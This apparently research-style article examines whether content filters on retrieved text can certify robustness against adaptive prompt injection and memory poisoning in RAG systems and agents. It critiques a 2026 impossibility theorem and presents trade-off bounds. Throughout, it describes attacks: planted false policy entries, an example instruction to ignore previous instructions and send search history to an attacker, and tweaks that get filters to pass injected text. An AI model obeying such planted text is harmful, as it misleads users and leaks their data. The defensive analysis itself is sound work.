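# Whether content filters on retrieved text can certify robustness against adaptive injection without provenance

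## Retrieved text, content filters and certificates

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a large language model's prompt. The model can then use private, recent or specialised material that was not in its training data. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as browsers and email to carry out tasks over many steps, often have a memory built the same way, in which they save facts and past interactions to look up later.

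Both designs are vulnerable because the answer depends on retrieved text, some of which comes from people the operator does not control. An attacker can steer the answer by planting text where the system may retrieve it (injected text). A common defence is a content filter, which admits or blocks a text based only on that text and the query. Researchers still disagree about whether such a filter can carry a guarantee, meaning a proved limit on the attacker's success that holds even if the attacker knows the filter. The alternative is to use provenance, meaning information about where a text came from, such as its author, the channel it arrived on or a digital signature.

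### How a stored text reaches the model

When a document enters the store, an encoder (itself a neural network) turns it into an embedding: a long list of numbers that works like a direction in space, with texts on similar subjects pointing in similar directions. When a query arrives, the same encoder embeds the query. A similarity function, often the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, then scores every document against it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the retrieval step as

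R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

where q is the query, D the store, E the encoder, σ the similarity function and k the number of texts returned. The model then produces its answer from the query, the k retrieved texts and a fixed instruction prompt.

That formula doesn't measure truth, so a retriever returns whatever lies close to the query, accurate or not, as Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG*. Suppose a company keeps its internal rules in such a store, and one entry says that expenses above $10,000 need approval. A new entry, written in the same style, says the limit is now $50,000. When an employee asks how much she can spend without approval, both entries score high and are added to the prompt. The finance department may have raised the limit, or somebody who wants a $40,000 invoice paid without approval may have planted the entry. This example is adapted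 from *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), which tests attacks on a fictional company's policy store and gives a false $50,000 limit as an example of what the attacker wants the agent to repeat.

Agent memory adds a writing step. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the model decides after each conversation turn what, if anything, to remember and writes it to the store. For each question, the system adds the most similar memories (ten in Bhowmik's tests) to the prompt. The store therefore grows during ordinary use. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compares this with a system that has no memory, where an attack ends with the request that carried it, whereas a false statement in memory comes back in every later session that matches it.

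### Who can plant text, and of what kind

Anyone with a website could attack a system that searches the web. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who put up malicious pages and push them into the top search results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) covers attackers who need no website because they add text to the posts of ordinary web users. Inside an organisation, the attacker may be a legitimate user of a shared store, which is one of the two cases Sharma treats. Agents also take in emails, files and tool output, and *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory, includes messages from other agents as a separate channel.

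The least obvious route for injected text is through the agent's own notes. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which agents write long-term memory. An agent may obey an explicit command to remember something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, summarise a long session when it runs out of context space, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The incoming text determines what the agent stores only in the case of an explicit command. In the other cases the model chooses the content, so a claim from a web page can re-enter the prompt months later as the agent's own summary. Attackers can make this more likely by repeating the claim, since the model treats repetition as a sign of importance when it summarises.

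Injected text may contain an instruction or merely a false statement. Xiang and colleagues give an example of each: an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the user's search history to an attacker's site, and the false statement that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain. Karunanidhi's false statements are more mundane. For example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted memory, written as an ordinary exchange with the assistant, gives the number as 15. A wrong number like this lacks the recognisable form of an instruction addressed to the model.

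The line between the two is a little blurry in practice, because a false policy can direct behaviour as effectively as a command. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide which states that it is standard procedure to re-enter credentials at a certain address, which is malicious. They class this as a weak-signal attack, whereas strong-signal attacks contain explicit markers such as "remember for future sessions". They tested four off-the-shelf detectors, and the best, which uses a large language model as a guard, caught 84% of strong-signal attacks and 43% of weak-signal ones. The weak-signal group also includes forged records of past tasks, so 43% is only a rough guide to how well detectors catch plain false statements. The $50,000 entry, if an attacker wrote it, belongs in the weak-signal group because it is one declarative sentence about company policy.

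### What content filters measure

A content filter is a function f(m, q) that takes a text m and a query q and returns 1 (admit) or 0 (block). Filters in use differ in the quantity they compute to determine the output.

Keyword rules test for particular strings. Bhowmik's version has eight patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "system prompt". It adds almost no overhead and flagged none of the ordinary conversations in the study.

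Perplexity filters measure how surprising a text is to a language model. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, use the average

−(1/n) Σ log p(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

over the n words of the text, where p is the probability the model gives each word after the words before it. (Perplexity in the usual sense is the exponential of this number, which leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.) The idea is that attack strings produced by automated optimisation tend to be garbled and so score high. They found the score of a whole text ineffective, and instead split each text in two and look for a large gap between the halves, or for one very surprising half.

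The premise fails when the injected text is fluent. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn injected text scores as more suspicious than a randomly drawn genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mohanty and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.25 and 0.12 on two standard question sets for PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that uses a language model to write false passages. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.760 on one question set, 0.548 on another and 0.197 on financial texts. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the injected passages tend to read more smoothly than the genuine ones. Reversing the filter to block smooth text would not solve the problem, because it would also discard the best-written genuine documents.

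Anomaly scores measure how far a text lies from a reference set of ordinary texts. The feature may be perplexity again, or similarity to the query, because attackers often copy the wording of the expected question so that their text is retrieved. Cheng and colleagues flag texts whose similarity to the query exceeds a high percentile of the similarities in a random sample of the store. Taken literally, this rule would flag everything a retriever returns, because those texts all come from the most similar 2.5%, which is about 67,000 texts in their store of 2.68 million. A workable version would have to compare retrieved texts with other relevant texts, but a well-made injected entry looks quite normal in that comparison.

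Trained classifiers are small language models fine-tuned on labelled examples, and their score reflects resemblance to the attacks in the training set. Model judges are general-purpose language models with a prompt asking whether a text is suspicious. Their verdict depends on the judge's background knowledge and on how much context the prompt supplies. Karunanidhi ran several of these filters on the same collections of texts:

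| Filter | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts with trigger words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple keyword rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 (classifier) | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (judge) | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (judge) | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |

The judges perform much better, and both are small models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better still. But the attacks in these collections are injections that carry instructions. The $50,000 entry has no trigger phrase, reads fluently, is about as close to the query as the genuine rule is, and resembles no known attack. A judge could confidently reject it only if it had the company's actual limit to compare against, and then the system would hardly need the store, as Karunanidhi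 remarks of screening in general.

Some defences called filters use more than the text and the query. Tran and colleagues' survey includes consistency filters, which compare the retrieved texts with one another, and reliability filters, which weigh the trustworthiness of sources. A consistency filter's result depends on how many of the compared texts the attacker wrote, and a reliability filter already uses provenance. Many systems run an ordinary content filter when a text is written to memory instead of when it is retrieved. The earlier check may have more context, such as the full turn of conversation and its speaker in Bhowmik's set-up, but if the rule uses only the wording, checking earlier adds no information about the text's origin.

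### Attackers who know the filter

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes the injected text to pass it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that defences should be tested only against this kind of attacker, with a large computing budget. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks on defences with low attack success rates against fixed templates succeeded in up to 50% of cases once the attacker could watch the results and revise. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, still found working injections against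 newer frontier models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

The changes an attacker needs to make can be trivial. Mohanty and colleagues built a defence with three layers: a content filter on incoming documents, a re-ranking of retrieved texts by trust, and a vote among three language models. It cut the success rate of the published PoisonedRAG texts from 79% to 1%. They then removed the copied question from the top of each injected document and added a plausible title, but left the false claim unchanged. All 500 documents passed the filter, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same attack on a system with no defence.

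The 1% and the 62% are both attack success rates, meaning the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result. They cover only the attacks somebody tried. Running more trials reduces the statistical error but doesn't show how well an attack nobody thought of would work, so each rate is in effect a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in testing never proves it robust.

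### Certificates and the cost of false blocks

A certificate puts an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success. In Sharma's definition, a system is secure at level (t, δ) if, for every attacker who injects at most t texts, the probability that the system gives the attacker's chosen false answer is at most δ. A certificate of (1, 0.1), for instance, means that no single injected text has more than a 10% chance of success. The probability comes from randomness inside the system, such as the sampling of the model's words, and the bound must hold for the worst attack, not just for the average one. If the whole system is deterministic, a given attack on a given query either always works or never does, so a certificate with any δ below 1 proves that no attack within that limit works.

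Every certificate holds only within its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can do, which here include t. A certificate can also be empty, since every system satisfies δ = 1. Xiang and colleagues put a lower bound on answer quality rather than an upper bound on the attacker's success, and they note that a lower bound of zero likewise holds for any defence. Their guarantee is somewhat stricter, because an answer can be wrong without being the one the attacker wanted. Sharma also states a theorem that no content filter can provide a useful certificate against an adaptive attacker.

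Under this definition of (t, δ), however, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect certificate. No injected text reaches the model, so δ is 0 for every t (setting aside the odd case where the model would have given the false answer unprompted). But the filter also rejects every genuine, useful text, which amounts to turning retrieval off. Any claim about a filter therefore needs to report both δ and the rate of false blocks, which is the share of genuine, useful texts that the filter rejects.

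An attack success rate doesn't show this loss either, because, as Karunanidhi observes, the rate can be low whether the memory resisted the attack or was made useless by the attack or the defence. The loss can be large. The classifier that flagged 42.8% of harmless texts containing trigger words flagged only about 4% of ordinary ones, so a company that stores many notes about computer security would lose harmless text at far above the average rate. Bhowmik cites a detector whose false alarms cut an agent's success at legitimate tasks from 69.0% to 41.5% when no attack was under way, as measured on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents.

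The harm from false blocks can also be small. Bhowmik ran a model judge over memories retrieved from conversations that contained no attack. The judge dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged and withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found that the content justified only 2 of the drops, but the accuracy of the answers did not measurably change. A dropped memory may have been irrelevant to the question, so a count of false blocks can overstate the harm.

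The filter has no such margin for error with the expense limit, because only one entry contains the new figure. If the finance department did raise the limit, a filter that blocks the entry leaves the system quoting $10,000 indefinitely, and employees keep seeking approval for purchases the company no longer wants to review. If an attacker planted the entry, a filter that admits it lets the $40,000 invoice through.

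## The 2026 impossibility theorem and the gaps in its proof

Theorem 1 in Sharma's June 2026 paper is that no content filter can provide a useful certificate. The paper presents SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), a defence for agents with persistent memory. SMSR attaches a cryptographic signature to each entry when the agent writes it. At query time it runs the model several times on random samples of the retrieved entries and takes a majority vote. Sharma uses the theorem to justify the signatures, since if no filter can reliably recognise a planted text by reading it, the system has to record where texts come from.

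That conclusion is probably right in some form, but the theorem as worded is false, and the proof would not cover most filters even with better wording. Some of the gaps are easy to close, but closing one of them requires a condition that the theorem doesn't mention.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 covers every deterministic content filter f(m, q) that runs at retrieval time. Deterministic means that the same text and query always get the same verdict. The attacker is adaptive and "unbounded", so there is no limit on the effort that goes into finding a text. The only stated assumption, which Sharma calls fluent embedding density, is that

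for any query embedding e* and any threshold τ > 0, some fluent text m has cos(E(m), e*) ≥ τ

where E is the encoder. The theorem concludes that for any target query q* there is an injected text m* with f(m*, q*) = 1. Sharma infers that any certificate with δ below 1 is empty.

In the proof, the attacker constructs m* by computing e* = E(q*) and writing a long, fluent passage on the topic of the query. By assumption, the passage's embedding can be as close to e* as necessary. The attacker then appends the false claim, for instance that expenses up to $50,000 need no approval. Because the claim is a small part of the passage, it moves the embedding only by an amount of order 1/length, and the passage stays above the threshold. The filter receives only the text and the query, and m* meets "any threshold-based criterion", so the filter admits it. The model then reads m* and repeats the false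 claim.

### Filters that contradict the literal statement

The filter that blocks everything is deterministic and uses only content, yet no m* gets past it. Since it also has a perfect certificate, it contradicts both the theorem and the inference about δ.

An allow-list is harder to dismiss as a technicality than that filter. Suppose a company has ten policy entries, and its filter admits only exact copies of them. An attacker can then plant only copies of genuine entries, and employees still get correct answers about existing policy. However, the system can never accept new information, which would defeat the purpose of an agent memory but might be acceptable for a staff handbook that rarely changes.

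The theorem's definition includes a list of approved texts that is fixed in advance, because such a list is a function of the text. But if somebody extends the list whenever the finance department issues a rule, it becomes a form of provenance, because it then records what a trusted author wrote.

The definition of "content" also matters. If each entry's text included its signature, checking the signature would be a deterministic function of that text. Some string with a false claim and a valid signature exists, so the theorem's conclusion would hold for SMSR's own signature check. But an attacker without the secret key has practically no chance of finding that string. (An attacker with unlimited computing power who had seen some signed entries could try every key, but signatures would then be worthless too.) A sound theorem therefore has to show that the attacker can produce the text, not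 merely that it exists.

### Passing the retriever is not passing the filter

Most of the proof concerns similarity to the query, which is what the retriever measures, and this part holds up fairly well. The density assumption is nearly trivial, since the query is itself a fluent text and has similarity 1 with its own embedding. (No text can meet a threshold above 1, but this slip doesn't affect the rest of the proof.) Sharma supports the assumption by noting that infinitely many points lie near e*, but there are only finitely many texts of any given length, and a particular point need not be the embedding of any of them.

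How far an appended sentence moves the embedding depends on the encoder and the sentence's position as well as its share of the length, so the claim that the shift is proportional to that share is too simple for real encoders. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) measured how similar a document's embedding stayed to the original after irrelevant text equal to 20% of its content was added. For one family of encoders, the average similarity was 0.885 when the addition came at the beginning and 0.963 when it came at the end. Another family gave 0.819 and 0.968, and a third 0.981 and 0.999. The smaller shift at the end favours the attacker, who can put the false claim there. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) likewise found that most of the encoders it tested give too much weight to the opening of a text.

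For the expense limit, copying the genuine entry and changing one digit should be enough, so the attacker doesn't need a long passage. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 encoders could match queries to the right text when the texts differed in numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, similarity was more closely associated with how numbers were written than with their values, although neither association was strong. An entry with $50,000 in place of $10,000 will probably have almost the same embedding as the genuine one.

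Strictly, high similarity doesn't guarantee retrieval either, because the injected text also has to outrank other entries. In one of Sharma's tests, the injected text was retrieved in every trial, but the system was retrieving 20 entries from a store with only 20 genuine ones, so the injected text had to outrank very few of them.

The more serious problem is the step from the retriever to the filter. m* is close to the query, but an arbitrary filter f may still block it. For example, a filter that blocks any text giving an expense limit other than $10,000 would block the entry that the proof constructs, even though that entry is fluent and on topic. An attacker could try "fifty thousand dollars" or "five times the previous limit", and a crude pattern-matching rule would miss some of these, but a capable model judge that knew the correct figure would catch many more. Every such judge may have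 a blind spot, but the proof gives no reason to think so. It covers filters that compare a score such as similarity or fluency with a threshold, provided the attacker can satisfy all the thresholds at once, but the paper asserts the result for every function of the text.

The $10,000 filter will block genuine text when the finance department raises the limit. This is a good objection to the filter, but neither the theorem nor its proof covers this kind of error.

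### What happens after the text gets through

The proof ends with the model repeating the false claim, but no assumption guarantees that it will. Sharma's own results show that it sometimes doesn't. In one experiment, the attacker could only talk to the agent, which then wrote the poisoned memory itself. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials, and the agent resisted the false claim in three of the 15 scenarios. Sharma attributes the resistance to implausible claims, such as those about acceptable use of equipment and approved vendors.

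If the model repeats an admitted claim with probability p, then the attacker succeeds with probability p, and the theorem could rule out at most certificates with δ below p. This gap matters for a model that rarely repeats admitted claims, but it matters less for the models tested so far, because the attacker can choose a believable claim. When Sharma planted entries directly in an undefended store, between 93% and 100% of the attacks worked. An explicit assumption that the model reliably repeats at least one false claim would close the gap.

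The theorem does not cover randomised filters. A filter that tosses a coin to decide whether to admit each text, regardless of its content, limits a single injected entry to a 50% chance of reaching the model. Setting aside unprompted false answers, this is a certificate of (1, 0.5), so δ is below 1. The certificate is poor, because the filter also loses half the genuine texts and an attacker who plants three copies gets at least one through with probability 7/8. A proof that covered such filters would have to bound probabilities, whereas Sharma's exhibits a single text that gets through.

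The form f(m, q) also excludes any filter that evaluates the retrieved texts together. Sharma tested a related check, modelled on a published defence called A-MemGuard. The check generates one answer with the memories and one without, and uses the second if the two diverge. The attack success rate was 3.8% over 450 trials with one planted entry, compared with 8.0% for SMSR in the same store. The check uses no provenance and has no certificate, and Theorem 1 doesn't determine whether it could have one.

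Sharma explains that the check worked because the model had no independent knowledge of the fictional company's policies, so the two answers diverged whenever the false entry was present. But the check would presumably reject many genuine entries too, since they concern the same policies. Sharma gives no utility figure for the check, so the 3.8% may come from a system that had largely stopped using its memory.

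### Does it follow that provenance is necessary?

Sharma concludes from Theorem 1 that a provenance mechanism at write time is necessary, and the paper's closing summary states more broadly that provenance-free defences cannot certify robustness against adaptive injection. Even a perfect proof of Theorem 1 would not support either conclusion, because it would rule out only deterministic filters that judge one text at a time by its content, and many other defences also work without provenance.

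SMSR's own sampling method is one of them. A note under the theorem exempts it because it is randomised, ignores content and relies on a limit on the number of injected entries. Sharma derives a bound of 10.4% on the attacker's success when at most one of 20 retrieved entries is planted. SMSR samples only signed entries, but the bound depends only on the number of planted entries among those retrieved, the number retrieved, the sample size and the number of runs. An unsigned store with the same limit would therefore get the same bound, which contradicts the paper's summary.

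A defender of the necessity claim could reply that somebody has to enforce the limit on injected entries. Sharma suggests write quotas for each user, rejection of near-duplicates and audit logs. Quotas depend on knowing who is writing, which is provenance. A duplicate check uses only the texts, but it will miss false entries that are worded differently enough. The limit may therefore be hard to maintain without provenance. That would be a different argument from Theorem 1, and it would need evidence about how real systems control who can write.

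Information can also come from sources other than authorship and counts. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) mentions consulting the user and checking a claim against external records. An agent that looked up the expense limit in the finance department's database wouldn't need to know who had written the memory entry. A repaired Theorem 1 could show at most that a filter needs something beyond the text and the query, and write-time provenance is one candidate.

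Provenance would not be enough by itself either. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves that an authorised component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. A hijacked plugin with write permission can sign false entries.

### The experiment offered in support

Sharma also tested a content filter directly, using the fictional company's policy store from the expense example. Each of the 15 scenarios pairs a correct answer with the false one the attacker wants, on subjects such as expenses, data retention, access control and incident response. The store starts with ten genuine entries, so unless some entries cover several scenarios, some of the false claims had no genuine entry to contradict them. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered employees' questions and judged whether each attack had succeeded.

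The home-made filter combined a list of forbidden keywords, a rough measure of entropy (how unpredictable the text is) and an anomaly score based on meaning. The attack designed to evade it used three entries of fluent policy text that contained no forbidden words and were highly similar to the genuine entries. All 15 attacks succeeded with the filter in place. Sharma's results for all the attacks by outsiders, converted from percentages to numbers of scenarios, are as follows.

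| Attack | Entries planted | Successes, no defence | Successes, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement of the false policy | 1 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Direct statement, identical copies | 3 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Paraphrases | 1 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Paraphrases | 3 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claim inside natural-sounding notes | 1 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claim inside natural-sounding notes | 3 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
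| Text designed to evade the filter | 3 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Sharma takes the last row as empirical confirmation of Theorem 1. The other rows undercut that reading, because the filter hardly stopped anything. At best it was associated with one fewer successful attack in 15, and it made no difference to the natural-sounding notes, which nobody had designed to evade it. An experiment on adaptive attacks needs a filter that works against ordinary ones, so that the attacker has some protection to overcome.

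Each cell in the table is a single run of the 15 scenarios. For 15 successes out of 15, the Wilson method, which Sharma uses for the repeated trials, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 100%. That interval assumes the scenarios are a random sample of policy questions, but the experimenter wrote them. In the same paper, one configuration of SMSR had an attack success rate of 13.3% (2 out of 15) in a single run and 37.8% over 450 trials. The 95% interval for the single run is about 4% to 38%, which barely includes the later figure. A difference of one scenario between two columns of the table could therefore easily be noise.

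The home-made filter still fails. A guarantee that it blocks every fluent false entry is refuted if even one gets through, and Sharma found plenty. But this filter's failure doesn't show that all filters fail, and a model judge with some knowledge of the company would have been a much harder test of that broader claim. Karunanidhi reports a larger experiment pointing the same way, in which screening contributed nothing measurable (0 of 360) against planted memories with nothing detectable in them, but that too is evidence only about particular screens.

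The experiment also doesn't show how much legitimate text a stricter filter would block. Sharma found that 90% of answers to ordinary questions were correct both with and without the filter, but those questions didn't test whether the filter would admit a genuine new rule that contradicts an old one. A filter could have scored well on both measures by blocking every change to company policy.

### The missing requirement

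Unlike Theorem 1, other impossibility theorems about filters require the filter to accept innocent inputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that screen prompts for an untrusted model. It requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, expressly to exclude a filter that rejects everything. It shows that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell attack prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, encrypted messages that take a set amount of computation to open, and uses a model specially constructed to open them. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary model reading a false expense policy.

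*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It proves that, under some conditions on the space of prompts, no rewriting rule can be continuous, leave all safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. It also shows that a rule can meet the first and third conditions without the second by replacing every prompt with the same safe one, but such a rule is useless. The theorem can't replace Sharma's, because a filter that either admits or blocks is not continuous, and the paper explicitly excludes such filters. The theorem also treats safety as a property of the prompt itself, whereas the harmfulness of the $50,000 entry depends on who wrote it.

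A sound version of Theorem 1 must therefore require the filter to admit at least a stated share of genuine, useful texts, including updates that contradict what the store already holds. Otherwise the fixed allow-list would meet the requirement. With this requirement, the filter that blocks everything is no longer a counterexample, and the filter that requires $10,000 fails once the limit changes. The attacker can also write what the finance department would write, which is much simpler than searching for a gap in the filter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a trade-off on this basis, for both deterministic and randomised policies, when the agent receives exactly the same information whether the message is genuine or planted.

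## Why identical text forces a choice between two errors

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state their trade-off as Theorem A.1. The theorem needs no assumption about embeddings and no search for a text that evades the filter, so it avoids most of the gaps in Sharma's proof. But it holds only where an attack and a legitimate event look exactly the same to the system, and someone has to show this for each system separately.

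### The paired-case theorem

The theorem concerns an agent that must decide whether to take an action a. The true state of the world, w, includes facts the agent can't see, such as who wrote a message. The agent sees only an observation O(w), which consists of the evidence it has verified and the information it could not verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian define this observation as everything available when the agent decides: the interaction history, memory, tool outputs and the results of any checks. A policy π gives the probability π(o, a) that the agent takes action a after observing o.

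One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. In one state of the world, w⁺, the department head did approve it, and paying is appropriate. In another, w⁻, the sender made the approval up. The two states form an indistinguishable pair if the attacker can produce w⁻ by changing only inputs under the attacker's control, if nothing the agent has verified rules the attack out, and if O(w⁺) = O(w⁻). For every such pair and every policy,

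π(O(w⁻), a) + (1 − π(O(w⁺), a)) = 1

The first term is the probability that the agent acts in the attack. The second is the probability that it blocks the action when the action is appropriate. Both states produce the same observation o, so the agent acts with the same probability p = π(o, a) in each. The terms therefore sum to p + (1 − p) = 1, and at least one error has a probability of ½ or more. If the policy is deterministic, p is 0 or 1, and one of the errors is certain.

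The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether there are pairs of identical texts, one from an attacker and one from a genuine author. Such pairs are easy to produce because anyone who can write to a store can copy a sentence. A pair exists if there is a harmful text that a genuine author might also write.

An attacker can sometimes reuse text that the genuine author wrote. Suppose the finance department cut the expense limit from $50,000 to $10,000 and deleted the old notice. Somebody who wants a $40,000 invoice paid without approval can repost the old notice word for word. A filter that uses only the text and the query has to treat the repost exactly as it treated the original.

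### What a certificate costs

For a content filter, the action is admitting an entry to the prompt, and the observation is the text m and the query q, with no verified evidence. Let p be the probability that the filter admits the entry that gives the limit as $50,000. If an attacker planted the entry, the false claim reaches the model with probability p. If the finance department raised the limit, the filter blocks a genuine update with probability 1 − p.

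Suppose the filter has a certificate of δ, and the model always repeats this entry once the filter admits it. Then p can be at most δ, so the filter blocks the genuine update with probability at least 1 − δ. With a certificate of 0.1, it blocks at least 90% of genuine updates with this wording, and with a certificate of 0.01, at least 99%. If the model repeats an admitted entry only with probability r, the attack succeeds with probability pr, and the minimum probability of blocking the genuine update falls to 1 − δ/r. This makes little difference for the models tested so far. With r = 0.93, the low end of what Sharma measured for entries planted in an undefended store, a filter with a certificate of 0.1 still blocks at least 89% of genuine updates.

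This gives a sound replacement for Sharma's Theorem 1. Suppose a genuine author might write a certain text, an attacker can write the same text, and the model repeats it if the filter admits it. Then no content filter can have both a small δ and a low rate of false blocks on that text.

Randomizing the filter doesn't help, because the two error probabilities add up to 1 for any p between 0 and 1. Tossing a coin just makes the two errors equally likely. Keeping the filter secret doesn't help either. Even if the company draws a new secret rule every morning, the two probabilities add up to 1 for each possible rule, so their averages over all the rules do too. The attacker can succeed without knowing the rule, by knowing how the finance department writes. A more capable model judge faces the same tradeoff as a keyword list unless it has another source of information about the limit.

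The argument also covers defences that Sharma's theorem leaves out, such as those that compare the retrieved texts or take a vote. Here the policy is the whole system, and the action is telling the employee that the limit is $50,000. If the store has the same contents in both states of the world, the system gives this answer with the same probability in both, whatever method it uses.

That lets us quantify the earlier suspicion about the consistency check in Sharma's experiments, which limited attackers to a 3.8% success rate. If the same entries had been genuine updates to the same store, the system would have passed them on to employees in about 3.8% of cases, because its inputs would have been the same. Sharma's own defence limited attackers with valid signatures to 8.0% in that store, so by the same reasoning it would have passed on about 8.0% of genuine updates that appeared in a single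 entry.

A company still has to choose p, and the best value depends on how often such entries are attacks and how much each error costs, neither of which can be read from the text. Suppose that wrongly admitting the entry costs $40,000 and wrongly blocking it costs $200 in unnecessary approvals. If 1 in 100 such entries is an attack, admitting them all costs an average of $400 per entry and blocking them all costs $198. If only 1 in 1,000 is an attack, admitting costs $40 and blocking about $200. Intermediate values of p give costs in between, so the company minimizes its average cost by always blocking in the first case and always admitting in the second. If it instead holds the entry back and asks the finance department, it is no longer relying on a content filter.

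### From one text to a population of texts

The paired-case theorem doesn't show how often such texts occur. If genuine changes to the expense limit are very rare, a filter could block all of them and still have a low overall rate of false blocks. A population version of the argument uses the total variation distance (TV), which measures how different two probability distributions are. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, a paper on software that tries to spot AI-written coursework, defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For a finite list of possible texts this equals

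TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P is the distribution of genuine texts and Q the distribution of injected ones. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no text can come from both.

Let b(x) be the probability that a filter blocks text x. Its rate of false blocks is Σ P(x)b(x), and it misses a share 1 − Σ Q(x)b(x) of the injected texts. The two errors add up to

1 − Σ b(x)[Q(x) − P(x)]

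To make this as small as possible, a filter should block every text that is more common among injected texts than among genuine ones and admit the rest. The subtracted sum is then exactly TV(P, Q), so for every filter, randomised or not,

false blocks + missed attacks ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

Suppose the policy store has three kinds of entries, and the filter can tell the kinds apart but can't distinguish between entries of the same kind.

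| Kind of entry | Share of genuine texts | Share of injected texts | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates an existing rule | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explains how to apply a rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Changes a rule | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The distance is ½(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the errors add up to at least 0.4, which is also the total of the last column. A filter that blocks only rule changes reaches this minimum, with false blocks of 0.1 and missed attacks of 0.3. If the company also blocks explanations, false blocks rise to 0.3 and missed attacks fall to 0.1, but the sum stays the same.

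The attacker can raise that minimum by changing the mix of injected texts. If they come in the same proportions as genuine texts (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), the distance between the two distributions is 0 and the two error rates add up to 1 for every filter. The filter that blocks only rule changes now misses 90% of attacks and still blocks 10% of genuine texts. A company that measured a sum of 0.4 against last year's attacks therefore has no guarantee that the sum will stay that low next year.

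*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) builds this response into its proof for document stores. The attacker plants a batch of documents around one target query. The filters examine each batch as it enters the store, using only the documents' embeddings and a fixed set of sample queries. For every such filter, the share of attacks caught minus the share of legitimate batches flagged is at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of batch. The attacker minimizes that distance by choosing how widely to spread the documents.

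### Which genuine texts to compare with

One objection to the example is that an attacker who plants harmless restatements of existing rules looks very much like a genuine author but achieves nothing. If only a rule change can do harm, every useful injected text belongs in the bottom row. The distance is then 0.9, and a filter that blocks all rule changes misses no attacks but blocks 10% of genuine texts. That 10% includes every genuine update. Within the bottom row, the distance is still 0 and the errors still add up to 1.

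An average rate of false blocks can hide this, so it matters which genuine texts go into the comparison. Garland proves that, for any group of students, the share of work a detector wrongly flags is at least the share of AI-written work it catches minus the distance between the group's writing and the AI's. If the distance is 0.05 and the university tolerates false accusations against 1% of the group, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written work. The same bound applies to the policy store, where the group that matters is genuine rule changes.

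A certificate makes the requirement stricter because it must hold for the worst text an attacker could choose. The filter must admit every text in the bottom row with probability at most δ, again assuming that the model repeats what it reads. With δ = 0.1, the filter blocks at least 90% of genuine rule changes, which is at least 9% of all genuine texts. The company might tolerate 9% if it saw only that number.

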